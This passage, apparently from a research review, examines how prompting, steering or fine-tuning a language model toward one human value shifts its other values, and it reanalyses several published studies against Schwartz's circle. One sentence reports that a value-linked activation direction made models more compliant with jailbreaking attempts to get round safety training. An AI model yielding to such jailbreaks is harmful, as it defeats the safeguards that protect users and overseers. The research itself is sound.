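The method has worked well outside value research. In *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture*, Locke (2019) used it on eight scales that describe how people in an organization treat one another, such as respectfully or competitively. The data met 283 of 288 predictions, for an index of 0.97 and a *p*-value below 0.0005. Locke also found that the scales were roughly equally spaced.

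The same method is much less decisive with fewer variables. *The Interest Profiles and Interest Congruence of Male and Female Students* reports an index of 0.81 for six types of career interest, with a *p*-value of 0.017. No other order fitted as well, but with six types the *p*-value cannot be lower than 1 in 60. An ordinary correlation test on the 15 pairs could easily have given a *p*-value below 0.00001.

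Average effects that decline in the right order aren't enough either, because averages can hide many individual pairs that don't fit the circle. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, language models rated 1,636 Chinese occupations on the same six types of interest. The average correlation was 0.094 between adjacent types, −0.077 between types two steps apart and −0.333 between opposite types. This pattern would get a perfect BMD-ρ score. Yet the correspondence index was 0.653, with a *p*-value of 0.136, so about eight of the 60 possible orders fitted at least as well.

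For a transfer matrix, the researcher can use the residuals in place of correlations, after averaging the two entries for each pair.

A low *p*-value rules out a random order but doesn't establish a full circle. If the four groups opposed one another as Schwartz predicts and the order within each group were random, most of these tests would still be significant. Researchers can test the order within groups by shuffling names only within each group. With hedonism counted as openness to change, ten values allow 144 such arrangements, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.007. If a model passes the general test but fails this one, it has opposing groups of values, but there is no evidence that spillover declines step by step.

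Shuffling names also treats the scores as fixed, so it can't show whether other questions or prompt wordings would have produced the same matrix. To test that, researchers have to resample the questions and prompts, and repeat the experiment on other models.

### Controls

Even a significant circular pattern could come from something other than the target value. When researchers prompt a model to answer as a person who cares about power, they both mention power and ask the model to play a role. A control prompt with an unrelated persona, such as a person who lives near the sea, isolates the effect of playing a role. If benevolence falls just as much under that prompt, mentioning power didn't cause the drop.

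Han and colleagues extracted a direction for each of ten values twice, once from answers to prompts that asked for the value and once from ordinary answers. The difference between the two directions was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. This is evidence that prompting a model to hold a value also has an effect that depends little on which value it is. Two-way centering removes much of this shared effect from a full transfer matrix, but a study that steers toward only one value has no column averages to subtract, so it depends entirely on the control. The equivalent control for activation steering is a random vector of the same length, and for fine-tuning it is training on the same amount of unrelated text.

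Researchers should also test several steering strengths. If spillover results from the change in the target value, the two should grow together. But very strong steering damages the model, and this damage can look like spillover. A model that answers two-option questions at random scores 50%, so a value that began at 80% appears to fall by 30 points and one that began at 30% appears to rise by 20. In tests by Abootorabi and colleagues, accuracy on the target values peaked at a multiplier of about 15 to 20 and then declined. Han and colleagues limited the strength by requiring that the model lose fewer than 5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

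Pushing in both directions helps separate damage from real effects. If raising power lowers benevolence, lowering power should raise it. For any non-target value,

part that depends on the sign = (change when pushing up − change when pushing down) / 2

part that doesn't = (change when pushing up + change when pushing down) / 2

Suppose benevolence falls by 6 points when researchers steer toward power and by 2 when they steer away from it. The average fall of 4 points is common to both directions, so it can't be evidence of a conflict between power and benevolence. Only the other 2 points of the 6-point fall depend on the direction of steering. The same check works for prompts, by describing a person who doesn't care about power, and for preference-based fine-tuning, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

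Finally, researchers shouldn't test a value with the same text they used to steer toward it, because the model may only be reproducing the style of that text. Han and colleagues extracted value directions from real conversations with chatbots and tested them on Schwartz's questionnaires, on dilemmas, and on 284 items in which the model rates how close a response is to its own thinking. Abootorabi and colleagues tested on held-out questions from the same dataset they used for extraction.

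Overlapping labels are a particular danger. Most of that dataset consists of arguments that annotators labeled with one or more values. If many arguments carry both "benevolence" and "universalism", the directions for the two will be similar because they share examples, and steering toward one will raise the other. Abootorabi and colleagues built a second set in which about half the examples had a single label, and used it to recheck the value directions but not the transfer matrix. Two-way centering can't correct this, because it removes only effects common to a whole row or column, and shared examples affect specific pairs. Shared examples also tend to affect neighboring values most, and the circle predicts positive spillover between those same values.

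## Prompting a model to hold one value

Adding one line to the prompt that names a value changes how a language model rates many other values. Rozen and colleagues tested this on six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each model completed the PVQ-RR 300 times with each of five prompts. The researchers ran the experiment at temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer, and again at 0.7, which makes the answers more random.

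The five prompts were:

- basic: the questionnaire's instructions and nothing else
- names: a title and a surname from one of five ethnic groups
- demographic: a random age, gender, occupation and hobby
- generated persona: a character sketch of two or three sentences that the model had written itself
- value anchor: a person who holds one stated value, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution"

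### Which prompts reproduce the human circle

Rozen and colleagues tested whether 300 runs of a model resemble 300 different people. They correlated the 19 values across the runs, drew a map from the correlations, and used Procrustes analysis to fit it to the human map. The table gives the misfit (1 − *R*²) at temperature 0.7, where lower values mean a closer fit.

| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Generated persona | Value anchor |
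|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Value anchoring fitted best in four models, tied with generated personas in GPT-4, and came a close second to demographic details in Gemma 2 27B. At temperature 0 it had the lowest misfit in every model, though Gemma 2 27B gave no usable answers to the demographic prompt. Across both temperatures, its misfit ranged from 0.10 to 0.23.

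The basic prompt did badly partly because all 300 runs asked the same question in the same way. The answers hardly differed, so the correlations mostly reflected noise. A poor fit here doesn't mean that the model's values conflict with one another. But GPT-4's answers to the basic prompt were odd in other ways. It ranked conformity to rules first and caring for those close to oneself 18th, while people rank them 16th and first, respectively.

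A value anchor gives a model a direct reason to trade off power against benevolence. Names and demographic details also make the answers vary, but a surname or a hobby gives the model little reason to make that trade-off.

### How spillover produces the correlations

Rozen and colleagues report correlations across runs, not a transfer matrix, but the two are closely related. Suppose the researchers use each of *n* anchors equally often, and ignore random variation between runs. If *T*[*a*, *i*] is the change that anchor *a* causes in value *i*, the covariance of values *i* and *j* across the runs is

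cov(*i*, *j*) = average over anchors of (*T*[*a*, *i*] − *T̄*[*i*]) × (*T*[*a*, *j*] − *T̄*[*j*])

where *T̄*[*i*] is the average change in value *i* over all anchors.

If there were no spillover, each anchor would raise only its own value and leave the others at their usual level. Every pair of values would then have the same correlation, −1/(*n* − 1), which is about −0.06 for 19 values. Power would correlate with achievement exactly as it does with universalism, so the correlations would not arrange the values in a circle. Neighboring values can correlate positively only if some anchors move them in the same direction.

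If spillover instead follows the cosine formula and the values are evenly spaced, the correlation between any two values is the cosine of the angle between them. The human-like map is therefore the sum of the spillover from all the anchors.

The map is a poor guide to the size of the spillover, though, because halving the spillover would barely change the map. Suppose each anchor raises its own value by one point but moves the others by only half of what the formula predicts. With 19 values, neighboring values would still correlate at 0.87, compared with 0.95 for full spillover, and the most distant values would correlate at −0.92, compared with −0.99.

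Rozen and colleagues also lined up the 19 sets of scores so that the anchored value always came first in the circular order, then averaged them. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbors scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance. In five of the six models, the pattern followed a sine wave. Since every value appears once at every distance from the anchor, a value that rises under all prompts can't produce this wave. Gemma 2 9B was the exception, even though its map was among the closest to the human one.

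The 300 runs also contain less information than 300 independent runs would. Each of the roughly 20 anchors gets about 15 runs, and repeated runs at temperature 0 give nearly identical answers. The correlations are then based on at most a few dozen distinct value profiles.

### Replication on other models

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) repeated the exercise with seven open models, including Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They used the 40-item PVQ and ten prompts, one for each of Schwartz's original values. Their prompts were more explicit than Rozen's. For power, they told the model to imagine being a person who "greatly values power" and then gave Schwartz's definition.

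All seven models produced a circular map. With equal numbers of runs for each prompt, the fit to human data (*R*²) ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, far above the chance level of about 0.17 that shuffled labels give for ten values. Newer and larger models did no better. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.76, while Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model from 2022, scored 0.78.

The mix of prompts mattered more than the choice of model, as one would expect if the correlations are averages over anchors. Yehudai and colleagues cite research finding that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. When they used runs without a value prompt to represent that group, the average fit rose from 0.79 to 0.83.

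The prompted models also answered yes or no to statements from outside the values questionnaire, 50 for each of many behaviors and views, on subjects such as politics, ethics and personality. Qwen3-235B tended to reject statements under an openness prompt that it agreed with under a conservation prompt, and the same was true of self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The oppositions therefore extend beyond Schwartz's own items. But this analysis compared only the four higher-order groups, so it provides no evidence about the order of individual values.

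### A full transfer matrix for GPT-4o

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes a table showing how each of ten prompts changed each of ten measured values, which is the kind of data needed to test for spillover. The paper also introduces a new set of test items, built from 104 queries taken from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each query.

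To find out which values these 520 responses express, the researchers had 681 people, about 46 per response, rate how similar responses were to their own thoughts and then fill in the 21-item PVQ. A response counts toward a value if its ratings correlate at 0.3 or more with the raters' scores on that value. This avoids relying on annotators' guesses, which can be very wrong. When the researchers checked samples from two existing datasets the same way, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels.

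The method has two weaknesses. With 46 raters, a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction comes up by chance about 4% of the time. Across 5,200 response-value pairs, chance alone could account for roughly 220 of the 549 links the researchers found. A response can also count toward several values. People who hold one value tend to hold its neighbors, so adjacent values probably share more responses than distant ones, which would automatically create some positive spillover between them.

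To steer GPT-4o, the researchers gave it a profile that read "You value" followed by the name of a value and its definition. They asked it to rate the responses as the human participants had, averaged the results over six versions of the question, and subtracted the model's average rating. The table shows how each score differs from GPT-4o's score without a profile. The rows and columns follow the order of the circle, starting with power, and the abbreviations are the first three letters of each value.

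| Prompted value | Pow | Ach | Hed | Sti | Sel | Uni | Ben | Con | Tra | Sec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +0.55 | +0.49 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.28 | −1.10 | −0.86 | +0.30 | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Achievement | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.28 | +0.10 | +0.63 | −0.67 | −0.07 | +0.26 | −0.01 | +0.29 |
| Hedonism | −0.09 | +0.17 | +0.77 | +0.24 | +0.07 | −0.83 | −0.89 | −0.46 | −0.29 | −0.06 |
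| Stimulation | +0.02 | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.33 | +0.24 | −0.82 | −0.25 | −0.29 | +0.14 | −0.23 |
| Self-direction | −0.14 | −0.12 | +0.27 | +0.10 | +0.48 | +0.06 | −0.32 | −0.29 | −0.17 | +0.39 |
| Universalism | −0.41 | −0.22 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +0.48 | +0.66 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.33 | +0.59 |
| Benevolence | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.36 | +0.44 | +0.24 | +0.11 | +0.41 | +0.21 | +1.08 |
| Conformity | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.33 | −0.24 | +0.36 | +0.19 | −0.03 | +0.38 | +0.06 | +0.45 |
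| Tradition | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.39 | −0.49 | −0.12 | +0.16 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +0.70 | +0.57 |
| Security | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.67 | +0.84 | +0.22 | +0.00 | +0.54 | +0.17 | +0.56 |

All ten prompts raised their target value, by 0.47 points on average. But only the universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction prompts raised their target more than any other value. The benevolence prompt raised security by 1.08 points and benevolence by just 0.11.

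*Value Portrait* lists pairs of values that behave as Schwartz's theory predicts. For example, the hedonism prompt lowers tradition and conformity, and the power prompt raises achievement. Averaging all 90 off-diagonal entries by their distance on Schwartz's circle is a better test of its overall fit, because the list includes only successes.

| Steps around the circle | Cosine prediction | Average change |
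|---|---|---|
| 1 (adjacent) | +0.38 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −0.38 | −0.23 |
| 5 (opposite) | −0.47 | −0.18 |

Adjacent values rose and distant ones fell. The gap between adjacent and opposite values was 0.42 points, or 0.90 per point the target gained, about half the 1.81 that the cosine formula predicts. The decline with distance wasn't smooth, since the averages at two and three steps were out of order, as were those at four and five.

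Two-way centering raises the linear correlation between the entries and the predicted cosines from 0.39 to 0.50. Shuffling the names of the values gives correlations that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.14, so 0.50 is about 3.5 standard deviations above chance. GPT-4o's spillover is related to the circle, but a developer who used the circle to predict an individual entry would often be wrong.

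Much of the departure from the expected pattern comes from one pair of opposing values, security and self-direction. The security prompt raised self-direction by 0.84, and the self-direction prompt raised security by 0.39. Without these two entries, opposite values fell by 0.37 on average, and the effect would keep declining through the far end of the circle.

### The power prompt and the effect of any persona

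Under the power prompt, achievement rose by 0.49 and security by 0.47, close to the predicted 0.44 for both. Benevolence and universalism fell about twice as far as predicted. Conformity rose by 0.30, although it was predicted to fall slightly.

Some of these changes have little to do with power. The same researchers gave GPT-4o 25 demographic profiles in the same format, such as "Your gender is male" or an age range, none of which named a value. All 25 lowered benevolence and raised security, and 24 lowered universalism. These profiles can serve as the control condition that the value prompts lack. The table shows the effect of the power prompt minus the average effect of the profiles.

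| Value | Cosine prediction | Power prompt | Average demographic profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (target) | +0.55 | +0.55 | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Achievement | +0.44 | +0.49 | +0.05 | +0.44 |
| Security | +0.44 | +0.47 | +0.33 | +0.14 |
| Hedonism | +0.17 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| Tradition | +0.17 | −0.35 | +0.14 | −0.49 |
| Stimulation | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Conformity | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.02 |
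| Self-direction | −0.44 | −0.28 | +0.06 | −0.34 |
| Benevolence | −0.44 | −0.86 | −0.45 | −0.41 |
| Universalism | −0.55 | −1.10 | −0.34 | −0.76 |

About half of the fall in benevolence also happens when GPT-4o takes on an ordinary demographic profile, and the other half is close to the circle's prediction. Measured against that profile, the puzzling rise in conformity disappears, along with most of the rise in security, which had seemed to support the circle. Tradition falls by about half a point, where the circle predicts a small increase. The rise in achievement and the falls in benevolence, universalism and self-direction hold up best in this comparison.

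The control isn't perfect, because demographic profiles are themselves associated with values. For instance, the Muslim profile raised tradition by 0.47, and the atheist profile lowered it by 0.51. Averaging over 25 profiles removes only some of this effect.

The general effect probably occurs because GPT-4o's default character is unusually benevolent, and asking the model to be a particular person replaces that character with a more ordinary one. Without a profile, the versions the researchers tested scored between 0.53 and 0.79 on benevolence, well above their own average rating.

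GPT-4o seems to have understood the benevolence prompt well enough. The researchers took the increase of only 0.11 in the benevolence score as a sign that the model "lacks a deep understanding" of benevolence. But a typical profile lowers that score by 0.45, so the prompt left it 0.56 points higher than a profile normally would. The large rise in security is harder to dismiss, because it was still 0.75 points more than under a typical profile.

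A general persona effect cannot explain why the security prompt raised self-direction by 0.84, since demographic profiles raised it by only 0.06. Many of the queries ask for advice, and a cautious adviser might express both values by telling people to protect themselves and make their own decisions. Nobody has tested this explanation.

A value prompt could also produce exaggerated answers partly because it makes the model follow instructions more closely. Han and colleagues, in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, isolated the part of a value direction that appears only when a prompt names the value. Adding that part to a model's activations made it more compliant, even in translation and in jailbreaking, where a user tries to get around a model's safety training.

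The persona effect matters less for the correlations that Rozen and colleagues report. Every anchored run uses a persona, so any change common to all personas is included in the average *T̄*[*i*], which the covariance subtracts.

### Free text and prompts with several values

Studies of what prompted models write, rather than how they rate responses, have mostly checked only whether the target value increased. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had Wizard-Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, continue 1,000 dialogues with a short reply that aligned with a named value. Their success score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.57 with a neutral prompt to 0.83. For each prompt, they measured only the requested value and left the effect on other values to future work.

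Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring spillover in *VALUEFLOW* by asking models to hold several values at once. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, on 500 questions. They extended the value anchor with four levels of intensity, from "strongly values" (+2) to "strongly rejects" (−2). A judge model then ranked each answer among texts for which the researchers had already estimated the intensity of that value.

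When a prompt named two similar values, their effects roughly added up, but with two opposing values, the models tended to favor one at the expense of the other. The most informative prompts told the model to reject two opposing values, such as conformity and hedonism. One value usually fell sharply while the other fell much less or even rose a little, whereas both should have fallen if values were independent. The circle predicts this imbalance because lowering one value pushes its opposite up.

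In prompts with five values, whichever value had an intensity of +2 dominated. When the prompt asked for strong universalism and strong rejection of the adjacent value, benevolence, the result was close to neutral on benevolence. This fits positive spillover between adjacent values, although a judge that confuses the two values would give the same result. Conformity fell under strong universalism even when the prompt asked for slightly more conformity. The circle predicts a slight rise, because the two values are only two steps apart. GPT-4o's conformity score didn't rise under the universalism prompt either (−0.03), so this may be a real departure from the circle.

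Prompts also affected some models much more than others. When the prompt told the model to strongly reject benevolence, benevolence fell substantially in Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 but stayed almost unchanged in Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4. If a direct instruction doesn't lower a model's benevolence, a power prompt probably won't lower it as a side effect, so the size of the drop in GPT-4o can't be used to predict the drop in other models.

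It is unclear how far questionnaire results carry over to free text. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a study, STONIC, that compared models' answers to the 40-item PVQ with their written responses to situations. Within the same model, the median rank correlation between the two was only 0.04. If models prompted to hold one value are equally inconsistent, a circular pattern of values in their questionnaire answers may not appear in their writing.

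Yehudai and colleagues offer some evidence in the other direction. They gave value-prompted models five further questionnaires, on subjects such as donations, helping others and everyday behavior, and calculated how each behavior correlated with each value. The resulting pattern had an average correlation of 0.59 with the pattern in humans. But most of these measures are also self-reports.

### Memorized questionnaires

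Because Schwartz's questionnaires are public, a model might reproduce the circle just by recognizing the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' familiarity with four popular questionnaires, including the 40-item PVQ. The table gives the averages for the PVQ. The baseline for the first two tasks is a rough estimate of what a model with little or no memory of the items could achieve, rather than chance performance.

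| Task | Average result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.37 | 0.41, for a general definition of the value |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | 0.57 | 0.41, for the weakest models |
| Name the value an item measures (F1 score) | 0.91 | 0.10, for guessing |
| Choose the answer that gives a requested score (average error in points) | 0.35 | 2.17, for guessing |

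The results show that models can interpret the questionnaire very well but haven't necessarily memorized its wording. When asked to reproduce an item, the average model did no better than a plain definition of the value would. The two tasks that models excelled at require little memorization. Anyone who reads that a man wants to be rich can guess that the item measures power, and a model that makes the same inference can easily pick the answer for a high power score. The strongest models seem to have memorized more. Across all four questionnaires, GPT-5 filled in 79% of the missing keywords, compared with an average of 39%.

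A model that understands the items and has learned Schwartz's theory could work out that someone who values power should reject the items about equality, and answer accordingly. Rozen and colleagues took their anchors from a different questionnaire, which prevents a model from matching words but not from applying the theory. Yehudai and colleagues' prompts are more vulnerable to this problem because they contain Schwartz's own definitions.

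GPT-4o was tested on new items with no published scoring key, and spillover still followed the circle to some extent, so recognition of a famous questionnaire can't be the whole explanation. The spillover was only half as strong as the cosine formula predicts, though, and much less regular than the maps from the PVQ. Familiarity with the PVQ could explain this by making the circle look neater than it is, but so could noisy items or the different models and measures used in the studies. Researchers would have to give the same anchored models both kinds of test to tell these explanations apart.

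Even a model that had never seen the PVQ might reproduce part of the circle from the language of its items. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) finds that embeddings of the PVQ-RR items, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, recover the value dimensions about as well as human answers do. The method had to be refined to reproduce negative correlations. Sentences about wealth and ambition are similar in meaning, so a model that rates one highly may well rate the other highly too, but a sentence about equality isn't the reverse of a sentence about wealth. Similarity between items therefore explains why neighboring values rise together better than it explains why benevolence and universalism fall when a model is prompted to value power.

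## Fine-tuning a model on one value

A prompt can name a value in a single line, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of example texts, and a text that expresses one value usually expresses others too. Training a model on texts that express power may therefore make it express more achievement and less benevolence, even if nothing in the model linked those values to power beforehand. To tell whether spillover comes from the model or from the training texts, researchers have to know which other values the texts express.

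### How researchers make training text for one value

One method is to train the model on arguments that people have labeled with the value, such as those from Kiesel and colleagues, although one argument often has several labels. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses fine-tuning, called value injection, to predict people's stances and behavior. Each model was given a whole value profile at once, so these models can't show how raising one value affects the others.

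Another method is to have a language model write the training text. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, generated everyday scenes and then actions that either express or suppress a given value. In one scene, a stay-at-home father is making breakfast. In the action that suppresses hedonism, he makes pancakes for the children instead of enjoying a cup of coffee, and concentrates on their happiness. Used as training text, this example would teach a model care for others at least as clearly as self-denial.

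The usual way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which increases

margin = log(*P*new / *P*old) for the preferred answer − log(*P*new / *P*old) for the rejected answer

where *P*old and *P*new are the probabilities the model gives an answer before and after training. Only the difference counts, so DPO teaches little about anything the two answers share and a lot about whatever tends to appear in just one of them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no rejected answers and teaches everything in the examples.

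A simple count shows how hard a set of preference pairs pushes on some value *B*:

push on *B* = share of preferred answers that express *B* − share of rejected answers that express *B*

Suppose the target is power, and 40% of the preferred answers also express achievement, compared with 10% of the rejected ones. The push on achievement is then +0.30. If 5% of the preferred answers and 50% of the rejected ones express benevolence, the push on benevolence is −0.45. The data alone would then produce what looks like circular spillover, so only spillover beyond the push is evidence that the model itself links the values.

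The way researchers pair answers can build part of Schwartz's circle of values into the training data. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) created 1,501 scenarios in which two of Schwartz's 19 values conflict, with one answer favoring each value. Judge models labeled every answer with one primary value and up to four secondary ones. The two main values in a scenario always came from different higher-order groups, which gave 132 combinations. Each value was therefore paired with about 14 others, with about ten training scenarios per pair.

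In the pairs that train a model toward dominance (power over people), the rejected answer is rarely one written to express achievement. It is just as likely to express a value at a right angle to power as one opposite it. Training therefore lowers the scores of the other three groups and mostly leaves those of power's own group unchanged. After mean-centering, dominance's neighbors within its group would seem to rise even if the model had not generalized at all.

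Researchers can also sort existing preference data by value. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) did this with four public datasets in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. A language model listed the values in each answer, and the researchers kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. If the original raters had rejected that answer, the researchers marked it as preferred instead. They did this for 35,352 of the 66,509 empathy pairs, so more than half of the empathy training rewards answers that raters had judged worse. Some of those answers may have been rejected for being inaccurate or unsafe, and the model may learn those faults along with the empathy.

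Two stronger models checked the sorted answers against the list of 15 values and found about five values per answer on average. Human annotators confirmed the target value in 77% of the answers they checked, but in only 38% of the empathy answers, perhaps because people expect an assistant to be empathetic and notice empathy only when it is unusually strong.

The average content of a dataset helps predict how a model's values will change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a report from the MATS research program, tests a version of the push calculation that uses activations instead of labels. For DPO, the researchers took the difference between the activations for preferred and rejected answers, averaged it over the dataset, and measured how far it pointed along each of 265 value directions. For most of the models they tested, the ranking of these predictions correlated positively with the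 actual changes, and using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions. The correlations were too uneven for the predictions to replace measurement, but researchers could use the same calculation to estimate from the data alone how much spillover to expect.

### Changes that any fine-tuning can cause

A model's values can also shift when it is fine-tuned on text that isn't meant to teach a value. In *VISA*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on mathematics, medicine and law. The models' scores moved sharply on a four-part scale based partly on the Inglehart–Welzel axes, which political scientists use to compare cultures. A study of value fine-tuning therefore needs a control trained on unrelated text. The scale doesn't measure Schwartz's values, so the result isn't evidence for or against his circular arrangement of them.

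A change in how often a model refuses requests can also move many values together. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, through each stage of its training. During supervised fine-tuning, values such as sensitivity to trauma rose, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom fell. DPO then partly reversed both changes. The test was biased because a refusal was the highest-scoring answer for some values. When the researchers wrote a version without refusals, the same values still tended to move together, though less strongly.

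Such a shift could produce the pattern that the circle predicts. A model that becomes more cautious would probably score higher on security and conformity and lower on stimulation and hedonism, which the circle also predicts when security is the target. Two-way centering can't remove this effect if only the security text makes the model cautious.

### What Value Alignment Tax measures

Chen and Shen built a dataset to measure side effects across all ten values. They wrote 264 scenes, two for every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as family, work and religion. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, such as "wealth" or "social justice", they generated one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 items. They set aside about 30% of the scenes, or roughly 80, for testing.

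The model rates each action from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the rating to a score between −1 and 1. They flip the sign if the action violates the value, so a higher score always means more support for the value. They then average the scores of the specific values that belong to each of Schwartz's ten values. The shift in a value is its score after the intervention minus its score before.

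From these shifts they define two kinds of measure. The first, gain-normalized deviation, is

GND[*A*, *B*] = average shift in *B* / size of the average shift in *A*

where *A* is the target. This is a row of the transfer matrix divided by the target's own change, so a full table of GND values would be an excellent test of the circular prediction. Chen and Shen define the measure but print no values for it. Their tables give only the target's gain and statistics based on the second measure, which is a coupling matrix:

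*R*[*u*, *w*] = rank correlation, across scenes, between the shifts in *u* and *w*

The coupling of one value, VAT(*u*), is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations in its row. For the whole system they define

nVAT = √(sum of all squared correlations) / √10

They also calculate a Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few values account for most of the coupling.

Coupling differs from spillover. Suppose an intervention lowers power by about 0.2 and raises benevolence by about 0.2 in every scene. Spillover is as large as the target's own change, but if the small variations from scene to scene are unrelated, the correlation is zero. Two values that don't change on average can also be strongly coupled, if they rise together in some scenes and fall together in others. So nVAT, whether low or high, doesn't show whether an intervention changed other values on average.

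### How large the coupling is

The published nVAT scores can't come from the published formula. A value's correlation with itself is 1, so the ten diagonal entries alone would make nVAT at least 1, but Chen and Shen report scores from 0.09 to about 0.16. If they left out the diagonal but otherwise followed the formula, a typical correlation between two values would be a third of nVAT, or 0.03 to 0.05.

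Another result suggests that Chen and Shen used a different calculation. By the formulas, nVAT is a kind of average of the ten VAT(*u*) scores, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. But their chart of those scores for the GPT model runs from about 0.25 to 0.55, while its nVAT with the same number of examples is between 0.12 and 0.14. The numbers would fit if they dropped the diagonal and divided by 10 instead of √10, and typical correlations would then be about 0.10 to 0.16. This is a reconstruction, and they don't describe such a change.

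Correlations of that size may be mostly noise. With 80 scenes, the correlation between two unrelated sets of shifts has a standard deviation of about 0.11. If each scene counts as one observation, ten unrelated values would produce an nVAT of about 0.11 under the reconstructed formula, close to the average of 0.12 in the main prompting experiments.

Chen and Shen's robustness checks don't show whether the coupling is due to chance. They recalculated the scores on random subsets containing 80% of the scenes and got similar results, but such subsets share most of their data, so even noise would look stable. The ranking of values was also similar with another correlation formula, but that check used the same data. A better check would be to shuffle the scenes separately for each value and recalculate nVAT, since any coupling that remained would be due to chance.

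### Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and DPO compared

Chen and Shen steered four models with prompts that named a value, defined it and gave two, four or eight examples of decisions that favored or disfavored it. They tried to raise security and to lower power, hedonism and stimulation. The table shows the gain, then nVAT, for prompts with eight examples. A positive gain apparently means the target value moved in the intended direction.

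| Target | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (raise) | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.11 |
| Power (lower) | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Hedonism (lower) | 0.44 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.09 |
| Stimulation (lower) | 0.51 / 0.11 | −0.14 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.11 | 0.56 / 0.12 |

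The gains range from 0.83 for hedonism in Gemini to −0.14 for stimulation in GPT-4o-mini, where the prompt weakened the value it was meant to strengthen, but nVAT hardly changes. Across the 16 cases, its correlation with the gain is −0.14, so a prompt that changes the target value a lot produces about as much coupling as one that barely changes it. Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains can come with different "taxes". The differences in nVAT are real for these scenes, but they are small and would be expected if nVAT mostly reflected noise and the choice of scenes.

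They also tried to raise benevolence and universalism. Benevolence rose in all 12 tests, by 0.08 to 0.24. Universalism was less predictable. In GPT-4o-mini it fell by 0.09 with two examples, then rose by 0.18 with four and by only 0.02 with eight. In total, they targeted six values and did not test achievement, self-direction, tradition or conformity.

Chen and Shen fine-tuned only Qwen3-4B. For each target, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They tested several checkpoints, or saved copies, from each training run, and the table gives the averages over these checkpoints.

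| Target | Gain, SFT | Gain, DPO | nVAT, SFT | nVAT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (raise) | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Power (lower) | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Hedonism (lower) | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Stimulation (lower) | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |

Chen and Shen write that SFT achieves higher gains with modest coupling, while DPO needs more coupling to reach comparable or higher gains. Their numbers support the claim about SFT only for stimulation. For power, the only target whose checkpoints they list individually, the best SFT checkpoint gained 0.029 and the best DPO checkpoint gained 0.125. DPO produced about 0.02 more coupling than SFT for power and security, but not for stimulation or hedonism. The hedonism comparison is weak because it rests on a single SFT checkpoint.

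Both kinds of training lowered security, so those runs can't show what happens to other values when security rises. Prompting the same model worked better for security (a gain of 0.16), hedonism (0.45) and stimulation (0.56), and about as well as DPO for power. If a few examples in a prompt change a value more than training on hundreds or thousands of items does, the training setup may have been poor, and these results are weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do.

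### The claim to recover the circle

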